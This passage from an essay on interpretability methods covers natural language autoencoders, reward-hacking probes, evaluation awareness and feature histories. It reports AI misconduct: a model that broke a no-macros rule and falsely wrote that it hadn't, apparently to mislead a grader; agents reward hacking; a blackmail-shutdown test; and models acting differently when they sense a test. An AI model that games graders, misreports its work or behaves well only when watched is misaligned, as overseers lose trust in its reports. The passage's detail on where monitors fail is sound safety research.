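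1. The researchers run the original model on a piece of text and record an activation h at one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h, but not the text, and writes several descriptions.
3. The reconstructor receives each description, but not h, and computes a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. The training program calculates the error ‖h − ĥ‖² for each description.
5. It adjusts the verbalizer to make descriptions with low errors more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

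If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.5, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first. The team calls the method unsupervised because nobody has to supply a correct description.

The researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average error divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation, regardless of the description, would score 0.

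The error can be low even if the descriptions are unreadable, since the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the descriptions did turn into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. To prevent this, the team first has Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this preparatory stage, the reconstructions explain 0.3–0.4 of the variance. The main training raises this to 0.6–0.8, while a penalty limits how much the verbalizer's writing changes.

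NLAs therefore start from a theory that activations contain a handful of features that help to predict the next words and that Claude can guess from the text. The team admits that its instructions suggest to Claude what to look for and introduce unknown biases. The descriptions became more informative during the main training, as measured by tests with known answers, so the training did more than preserve Claude's guesses. But the descriptions kept Claude's style of short paragraphs with headings. The team also checked whether they carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

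### False details

The descriptions often get details wrong. For a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. For a passage on Korean history, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

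The researchers could identify these mistakes by rereading the text. They can't check a description this way when it attributes a suspicion or a plan to the model. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

NLAs may also miss some hidden goals. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that a model can describe only some of its internal representations, and that much more of its processing is automatic. If a goal operates through that automatic processing, a method that relies on description may not reveal it.

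### Replies in Russian

NLAs were most useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" probably wasn't the cause, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before it, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

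They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat each user as a native speaker of that language who was writing in English.

This suggested a mistake in the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this mistake.

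People used an unexpected clue in the descriptions to form a hypothesis about the training data, then found the mistake in the data itself. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the replies. Even so, the examples are better confirmation than another description would be, because they don't depend on the NLA being right.

### Changing a reward into a penalty

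In the experiment with even and odd numbers, the NLA descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward and that the situation might be a test. To check whether the information about the reward affected the model's answer, the researchers edited the descriptions for the token at the end of the reward rule, replacing mentions of reward with penalty. The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into activations. The researchers then used the difference between these activations as a direction, which they added to the model's activation at that token only.

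The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without the edit or when the team added a random direction instead. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so it apparently changed the model's choice by changing how the model represented the rule.

This fits a model that aims for points, but the edit could also have merely weakened the rule. The model always gives odd numbers when there is no rule, so weakening the rule would have the same effect as reversing it. Asking for any number, odd or even, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the model aims for points, it should then choose odd numbers more often when even ones are penalized than when there is no rule. The behavior also varied with small changes to the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

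A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview looks more like a hidden goal. The model had instructions to complete a programming task without macros (reusable shortcuts in code), but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain why, but the NLA descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. If misleading graders were a goal, the model would also do it by other means in other tasks, and a single case doesn't show whether it would.

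### Does the model think it is in a test?

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer or mention a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

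To measure how often this happens, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and obtained a description of each. A language model graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted the conversation as "aware" if even one of the 50 referred to a test. Because one description is enough, a grader that wrongly flagged just one in a thousand would mislabel about 5% of conversations.

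The grader's instructions also contain a theory of what counts as awareness of being tested. A description that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" counted (GPQA is a well-known science benchmark), but one that mentioned "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Yet recognizing the style of a question is closer to representing a topic than to believing that one is taking a test. The grader flagged two of 50 sampled ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, and in both, people had been discussing how to design tests.

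Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether the measurements changed too.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) first compares tests with real use. On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. They did so in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting files, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

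They also steered the model along a direction, which they computed by subtracting its activations on a neutral prompt from those on a matching prompt that described the situation as a test. Adding this direction raised the measured awareness in all six tests, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

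The comparison with real use is the weakest of these checks, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary requests in topic and style as well as in whether they are tests. Rewriting the prompts has a similar problem, since it also changes their style. Steering is a more direct check because the steering direction comes from explicit statements about testing, but it shows only that the NLA can detect a belief that the researchers have tried to strengthen or weaken. Together, the results make it likely that the measure tracks something related to the belief. They don't show that Opus believed it was being tested on 26% of the coding problems, and the team warns against reading the numbers that way. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to cover a long response.

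### Auditing the planted goal again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the model that Marks's team had trained to please reward models. They trained the NLA and an SAE on general text, without the invented documents. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they found it in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

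In a typical success, the agent asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read the NLA descriptions of the response, some of which described the behavior as an example of a known flaw in reward models. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none that the agents could connect with reward models in general, so it helped them see individual habits but not their common cause. NLAs didn't help the agents find more of the habits. They also didn't help when the agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents.

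This is an improvement, but the experiment relied on prior knowledge in several ways. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for flaws in reward models. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the invented documents too. When it mentioned the Oxford study, it might have been drawing on its own training and not on the activation. The mention would still help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but it would be weaker evidence about what the model was computing at that moment.

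The grading also depended on a definition. The researchers adapted earlier instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, and adjusted them until the grader agreed with their own judgement of 22 reports. An agent won if it showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. By the definition above, this is knowledge of a reward rule. The evidence that the model acts on that knowledge as a goal comes from its behavior, especially its use of flaws the researchers had left out of training.

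### Probes for reward hacking

NLAs generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so running them throughout a model's training would take far too much compute. Linear probes need much less. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire used linear probes to look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by stealing the answers.

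Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The company tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. It defined reward hacking broadly, to include copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

To build a detector, the researchers wrote simple code examples and took the difference between average activations, the same calculation used in the simplest lie detectors. They then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated the resulting direction. One passage explained that manufacturers might design computers to do well on a speed test without being fast in normal use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in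 the maps.

These passages have little in common with the code examples apart from the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction probably isn't just a quirk of the examples. But the passages only describe cheating, and DeLeeuw's team found that latents for deception in text can be inactive when a model lies. Goodfire has better evidence from the agents themselves. The probes detected cases of hacking that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning, and they generalized well beyond their training data.

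This evidence doesn't establish that models "know" they are cheating. The signal might reflect an awareness of breaking the rules, a suspicion that the task is a test, or just the topic of scoring. It also doesn't identify a goal, because different goals can lead to the same cheating, just as a student may copy answers to get a good grade or to go home early.

A better choice of examples can exclude some of these alternatives. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a direction based on passages where a model decides to hack and passages where it decides not to. The researchers calculate differences within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so the subject of the task should largely cancel out. However, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, a study of agents in a simulated household and an online shop,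 reports that scores from activations aren't enough to guide a response to hacking without information about the agent's situation.

A detector also has to keep working as the model changes. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model without any model-generated examples of hacking. After further training made hacking more common, the same monitor detected it in a later checkpoint.

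### Which step found it, and which step confirmed it?

Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification applies to each of these studies:

| Case | What led to the hypothesis | What tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | A definition of a goal and a search for matching heads | Copying the heads' outputs into another language |
| Planted goal, human teams | Odd behavior, SAE latents and training data | The organizers' knowledge of the goal |
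| Replies in Russian | NLA descriptions | Faulty examples in the training data |
| Points for even numbers | The model's answers and NLA descriptions | Changing "reward" to "penalty" |
| Awareness of tests | NLA descriptions | Real use, steering and rewritten prompts |
| Reward hacking | A definition of hacking and examples written to fit it | Strongly activating texts and agents' behavior |

The NLA helped most clearly in the Russian case, where it gave the researchers an idea they probably wouldn't have had otherwise. Goodfire's probe could not have done that, because someone had to think of reward hacking before building it. But every test in the last column relied on some theory. Even in the Russian case, the researchers had to work out what kind of training example would produce the behavior before they could recognize one in the data.

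## Grouping a model's concepts by how training produced them

Researchers could not explain why Claude answered some English messages in Russian until they found faulty translations in its training data. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models learn, thinks interpretability researchers should routinely examine training. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, she compared people who study only finished models to naturalists before Darwin. Cuckoos evolved to trick other birds into raising their chicks, but Europeans who didn't know this saw the host bird's care as an example of Christian hospitality for centuries.

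A sparse autoencoder (SAE) groups examples in whatever way gives a short description, and a linear probe groups them by a researcher's labels. Her idea suggests another method, closer to cladistics, that would group the things a unit responds to by how training brought them together.

### How a finished model can mislead

Saphra's first premise is that people invent causes too easily. If part of a model tracks the grammar of a sentence, researchers tend to assume that the model needs that part to handle grammar.

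Her second premise is that training produces structures that don't do what they appear to do. Some are vestigial, like the human tailbone, meaning they helped early in training but no longer do. Others are side effects that never helped, as some biologists think the human chin is. Vestigial structures are plausible because models work differently early in training. Language models, for example, first predict words from how common they are, then from the previous word, and only later from longer stretches of text.

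The third premise is that studying the finished model can't reliably separate these leftovers from the parts that matter. Researchers can remove a part and see what breaks, but this puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the model may fail for unrelated reasons. The rest of the model may also have become entangled with a vestigial part, so that removing that part does damage. And a part that now seems unimportant may have been essential for learning, just as webbing may help an animal glide before its descendants have wings.

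Saphra argues that training history can help separate these cases. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time. She therefore recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints.

Image classifiers illustrate the second premise. Many contain neurons that respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats. Saphra explains in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that classifiers improve when researchers prevent such neurons from developing, even though the neurons seem obviously useful for recognizing that class. Later work found that they were a remnant of early training. Researchers learned that the neurons were unnecessary by changing the training, and could not have learned this just by watching them appear.

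In another case, observing the models during training was enough. Saphra's colleagues had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds, and the finished models fell into distinct clusters that handled new examples differently. The clusters might have been separate endpoints of training, or one might have been an earlier stage of the other. Across checkpoints, models near the center of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

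Saphra's argument for studying training history applies only to claims about why something is in a model and whether the model depends on it. A researcher can establish from the finished model alone that a neuron activates on French text, or that a probe can read some piece of information.

### Watching a model learn grammar

Saphra's main evidence comes from masked language models such as Google's BERT, which learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. If the hidden word is "builds" in "The bird builds nests", one attention head will give most weight to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". Nobody designs the heads to do this. She calls the pattern syntactic attention structure.

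In 2019, one group observed that the attention of certain heads matched the grammatical links that linguists draw between words. Another group found that removing these heads harmed the model more than removing others did. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra explains why she found this evidence insufficient and describes three further tests from a study led by Angelica Chen.

The team first compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Models with more of the structure were not significantly better at predicting words or on a standard grammar test. A researcher might have concluded from this comparison alone that the structure was unimportant.

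The team then trained BERT from three random seeds and measured the structure throughout training. The structure appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, just as the error in predicting words fell sharply. The grammar scores jumped immediately after the structure leveled off.

Finally, the team changed the training to encourage the structure, and both the structure and the jump in grammar scores appeared earlier. When they instead suppressed the structure, it never appeared and the scores stayed poor.

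This is strong evidence that the structure helps BERT learn grammar. Encouraging it made grammar improve earlier, which would not be explained by suppression harming grammar in some other way. The experiment is less informative about whether a fully trained BERT still needs the structure. In the long run, suppressing it briefly at the start of training improved the model, while encouraging it did not.

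The team also needed a theory before it could track the structure, because it measured the structure against the linguists' account of grammar. Researchers can use checkpoints to see when something changes, but they still have to decide what to measure.

### From one experiment to a program

Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, extend the argument to AI research in general in their position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026). They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behavior as well as why it gave a particular answer. They would measure progress by whether researchers can first predict a property before training finishes, then intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property. Researchers can already predict a model's average error from its size and computing budget, but not which biases or abilities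 it will have.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more optimistic. They point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and error during training, so the obstacle is complexity. They expect a mathematical theory that describes training much as mechanics describes moving objects, and they compare interpretability to biology. However, this theory would mostly concern coarse averages, so it might predict how quickly a model learns without identifying which of its features represents lying.

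### The neuron that learned "do it yourself"

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, scales a fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the activation. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. If superposition is the cause, the mix of things any one neuron responds to is arbitrary, and researchers need a tool such as an SAE to separate them.

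In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. His main example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy". As training continued, it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might report an arbitrary mixture of "iy" and "do it yourself", but the intermediate step, "diy", shows how the two are connected.

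Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. The phrase belongs with "iy" because of its history, just as snakes belong with the four-limbed vertebrates because of their ancestry.

Cammarata also reinterprets the older evidence from image models. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a now well-known circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. Researchers had also found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the same model, InceptionV1. After some changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of that layer's neurons. Smaller versions still kept unrelated things in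 separate neurons, but had one neuron for many kinds of car where larger versions had several for specific kinds.

These results are a serious challenge to superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1. They are less decisive for language models, where Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative values, its two "poles", separately:

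| Estimated share of poles | Description |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase since then to better tools and newer models, but warns that the new figures also depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff below which the audit ignores activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look less interpretable than it is. One tool looked only at earlier text, so it missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated jobs were cases where the next word was "boat". Cammarata treats the percentages as a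 rough guide, and included them because early reviewers wanted a number.

The figures come from judgements about what the neurons do, so they don't show how many neurons developed the way the "iy" neuron did. Someone also had to decide that steam engines and the *Titanic* are related, which is Goodman's problem with similarity again. A record of how a neuron developed can get around this problem by showing whether one use grew out of the other.

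But a growth story can also be made up. Almost any two topics can be connected by small steps, such as from "diy" to plumbing to drains to hospital hygiene. We can at least use checkpoints to test whether the steps happened in that order. I would also want judges to compare real growth sequences with shuffled ones, without knowing which were which. If they found both equally convincing, the stories would explain very little.

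### What other researchers found

Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAEs. Cammarata's colleagues then published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero increased the model's error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team accepts that some neurons really are mixed, and classifies neurons more by what drives them and what uses their output than by whether the texts that activate them look alike.

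In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the anonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models. They measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is far too many for a person to read, even if each has a clear meaning. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate next.

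Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, partly support Cammarata but explain some odd mixtures without appealing to training history. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on another about the author of a Gospel (John). It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, so it has a single function when judged by its effect. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

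The "iy" and "John" neurons both look arbitrary if you group inputs by resemblance. The "iy" neuron's mixture of inputs grew by recursive generalization, while the "John" neuron's inputs share an effect. A mixture can therefore be reasonable without having grown by recursive generalization.

Neurons may also be the wrong units for tracing descent. Biderman's team cites a 2024 study, also led by Tigges, that followed several mechanisms through training and across models of different sizes. The general mechanisms stayed much the same while the neurons taking part kept changing. If this is common, a single neuron's history may differ from that of the mechanism it belongs to.

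### Following features across checkpoints

An SAE latent has no fixed identity from one checkpoint to the next. Separate SAEs trained at each checkpoint produce unrelated lists of latents, and an SAE trained on the finished model may not work on earlier checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried both approaches on Pythia-160M and found that neither produced a list of features that was shared across training and had only a few active at a time.

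A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one set of latents for several checkpoints, with a separate direction for each latent at each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the lengths of these directions to judge whether the checkpoints share a feature. If a latent's direction has length 3 at the first checkpoint and 1 at the second, its score is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, so it belongs mostly to the first. A score near 0.5 means both checkpoints have it. But the crosscoder is a trained approximation, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns against treating its features as ground truth.

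Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained separate SAEs and matched their latents afterwards. They used four layers and seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from before training began to the final step. Two latents counted as the same feature if the best overall matching paired them and their activity across 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. A chain of such matches formed a lineage.

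Most of the change came early. After the first 1% of training, new features appeared about 40 times less often per step. The team then found 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger that stayed stable across at least four of the six later checkpoints. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 were already present after the first 1% of training.

To test whether these long-lived features matter, the researchers removed them all at once and measured the rise in prediction error, in units called nats. They did the same for about as many features from two other groups:

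| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Similarly broad but shorter-lived | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | +0.24 |

A rise of 0.90 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 41% of the probability it gave before. The long-lived features mattered most in both models, although the margins of error for the first two rows overlap in the smaller one.

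The detailed results give less support to the idea that training history picks out meaningful concepts. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 features had no clear meaning or responded to junk text such as unreadable characters. Removing those 19 raised the error by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, which had clearer meanings, raised it by only 0.001. About a third of the long-lived features were already weakly active before training began, so they come partly from the random starting weights and the text.

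Errors in matching could distort the lineages too. Suppose a model didn't change, but each new SAE recovered a given feature only 70% of the time. After six transitions, about 12% of lineages would be unbroken (0.7⁶), and the rest would look as if their features had died. Stecher's team ran controls with new random starts and larger training budgets for the SAEs, and calls its evidence correlational. Paulo and Belrose's results with different seeds give good reason to take this source of error seriously.

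Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is easier to follow with neurons because each neuron keeps its place in the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, and that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

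### Is it really descent?

Interpretability researchers have one advantage over biologists. Cladists have to infer ancestors, while a company can save as many checkpoints as it likes, restart training from any of them and change one condition. Felsenstein's problem of choosing the wrong tree hardly arises when someone has recorded which model came from which.

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints, even when they allow some access to a model's internals. A complete set of checkpoints also doesn't show which feature at one checkpoint corresponds to which at the next. Researchers still answer this question of homology by measuring similarity.

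Similar features in separately trained models are like the wings of birds and bats, because the models did not inherit them from a common ancestor. In *How a model got its weights* (2026), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes a study of models that saw the same text in the same order but started from different random numbers. Their predictions quickly became more alike, then grew apart, then slowly converged again, and this second convergence was clearest in larger models. Trott suspects that word frequencies cause the early agreement, and that the larger models later settle on the same general account of language.

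Interpretability researchers have good reason to look for convergence, which cladists try to exclude because it hides ancestry. If many separately trained models develop the same feature, it is probably useful for predicting text, and an explanation of it may apply to models that nobody has examined. But researchers can't simply reuse a probe's direction from one model in another, because each model has its own coordinates.

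Models fine-tuned from the same base literally share descent, since each began as a copy of the same weights, but they don't necessarily inherit every feature they have in common. Suppose two companies fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, and both chatbots learn to flatter users. Both may have inherited a feature for praise from Llama, while each company's training separately connected it to the user's opinions. The praise feature would then be homologous, but its use in flattery would be convergent. An auditor could check whether the connection already existed in the original Llama.

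The history of features doesn't have to form a tree, either. Engineers can average the weights of two fine-tuned models, which gives the new model two parents. They can also train one model on another's output, which resembles the transfer of genes between unrelated bacteria. Within a single model, one feature can split while others merge. Stecher's team draws its features as a network in which a feature can have several parents. Nearly all the links between long-lived features reflect overlapping contexts, not one feature strictly containing another.

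A deeper difference is that organisms reproduce and compete, while training adjusts a single model. Some researchers describe circuits, or groups of parts that work together, as if they competed to survive training. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with this view but came to think it assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as one circuit. The post suggests looking for parts that training selects together. Biologists could usually identify an organism before asking about its ancestors, but interpretability researchers may need a model's training history to decide what its units are.

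### Should origin or present role define a deception feature?

Philosophers of biology disagree about a similar question, whether a part's function depends on its history. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan argued in the 1970s and 1980s that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part exists or persists. On their account, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes now to some ability of the whole system, whatever its past. A doctor can work out what a heart does for circulation without knowing how it evolved.

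The historical account easily explains malfunction, since pumping is still the function of a heart that has stopped. The causal-role account can assign a function to a part that has acquired a new use by accident. But it requires someone to choose which ability to explain, because the heart's noise also has a role in helping doctors diagnose disease.

For a language model, a historical definition would call something a deception feature if training kept it because it helped the model cause false beliefs. A causal-role definition would require it to help the model do so now. Two imagined cases show how these can diverge:

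| Feature | Kept because it deceived? | Helps the model deceive now? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned for writing villains in novels, now used to mislead a user | no | yes |
| Learned for fooling a grader during training, now unused | yes | no |

In the first case, training rewarded the model for predicting fictional dialogue, and a new situation leads it to use the same feature to mislead a real person. A search limited to features that training had rewarded for deception would miss this one. If later training had rewarded the model for misleading people in this way, that training would also count under the historical account. In the second case, engineers have fixed the grader and the model now answers honestly, but the feature still activates whenever a grader comes up. A lie detector built on that feature would give false alarms.

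Real models contain milder examples. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came next. They form early in training, as models become better at learning from examples in a prompt. Biderman's team cites evidence that models rely on these heads less for a task once they have memorized it. The "iy" neuron is the opposite kind of example, because its origin would poorly describe what it does when it detects "do it yourself".

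I think anyone trying to detect or prevent lies should define a deception feature by what it does now, because a user can be misled whatever the feature's origin. But one experiment on the finished model won't establish what the feature does. Saphra's point about entangled parts means researchers need to show more than that removing the feature damages the model. They should be able to change whether the model misleads someone while leaving its other abilities mostly intact, and do so in situations unlike the ones where they found the feature.

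Training history can help researchers choose where to test a feature. If a feature grew while a model was learning to fool graders, researchers should test it wherever the model's work will be graded, including on tasks where the model has behaved well so far. They should also monitor the unused feature in the second case, because further training might bring it back into use. Shone and Dunlap's results on forgetting suggest that a model can keep much of what it learned even after it stops showing it in its behavior.

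## Whether concept discovery should be theory-free

No method of finding concepts is free of assumptions, but researchers can choose when to bring in a theory of what they are looking for. They can define deception before they examine a model, or collect patterns first and then ask which ones involve deception. In interpretability, the better choice depends on the task. Andrews thinks science goes worse when researchers suppress their theories, while Termine and colleagues treat the value of theory as an open question.

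### The case for holding theory back

Our idea of deception comes from dealing with other people. A human liar usually knows the truth, wants someone to believe otherwise and has to keep the story consistent. One word covers all of these because they usually occur together in people, but in a language model they might occur separately. The model could have one pattern for contradicting what it represents as true, another for staying in character, and none for lying in general. A probe trained on the human category would then detect whatever mixture of these patterns the training examples happened to contain.

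The failures of lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie are compatible with this. But poor training examples could also explain them, since von Klinski's team made a probe work in more settings by writing better examples.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by the company's interpretability team, describes a clearer case of an unexpected division. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two researchers the team supervised, were using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study why models make things up. They stumbled on some latents that were active on a name only if the model knew facts about the person or thing named, and others that were active only if it didn't. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. The latents track whether the model recognizes the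 name in the question, whereas someone reasoning from human ignorance might have looked for doubt about the answer.

However, feature absorption shows that an SAE doesn't automatically follow the model's own divisions. Researchers who set aside the human theory of deception still assume that short descriptions are the right ones.

Researchers can also justify using a human concept of deception if their aim is to protect people from being misled, because people's standards should then determine which outcomes count as deception. Those standards don't determine what happens inside the model when it deceives someone, so researchers can define the outcome firmly without assuming what mechanism produces it.

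The remaining argument for unguided search is that a guided search misses whatever researchers didn't name in advance. A probe for lying would not have led Anthropic to the faulty translations behind Claude's replies in Russian. But unguided searches can miss things too, because an SAE may have no latent for something rare in its training text.

### The case for starting with a target

Work on SAEs and contrast-consistent search showed that many groupings fit the same activations. Experiments can rule out some of these groupings whatever anyone's purpose is, so people who conclude that only a purpose can select among them go too far. For example, by switching off parts of the "short" latent, Chanin's team learned that the model was using "starts with S" on that word.

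However, experiments don't determine which differences matter. Suppose a model uses one mechanism to flatter a user about a bad poem and another to hide a failed test from an engineer. Interventions could establish that the mechanisms are separate, but not whether a deception detector should cover both. A company worried about sabotage might want it to cover only the second, while a consumer watchdog might want both. As Gilmour argued about plants, which grouping is better depends on what it will be used for.

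A safety claim also needs a target whose absence can be tested. If an SAE finds no latent for deception, the model may be honest or the SAE may have missed the deception. With a definition of deception, researchers can plant known cases and count how many a detector catches. If it catches 60% of planted lies and a model lies five times, the chance it misses all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. This assumes that real lies resemble the planted ones and that the misses are independent. The misses would not be independent if a probe tracked obedience instead of honesty, because it could then miss every lie the model was instructed to tell.

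Researchers can define a target by how severe and widespread a fault would have to be, without naming a concept inside the model or knowing the fault's mechanism. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this when it argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, separately from its argument that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes and an assessment of the current models' alignment. Anthropic lists several limitations, including the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than it believes.

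A safety claim needs a stated outcome, but only some safety claims also need a stated internal pattern. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team he leads, Nanda describes completely reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception as a narrow ambition.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for finding concepts that nobody can name yet. On this view, researchers would usually use other methods to detect or change concepts they already know.

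The evidence on known concepts comes mainly from two comparisons in 2025. In one, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier and also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes and mislabelled examples, where an SAE might have had an advantage. The SAE-based classifiers still didn't outperform those using raw activations.

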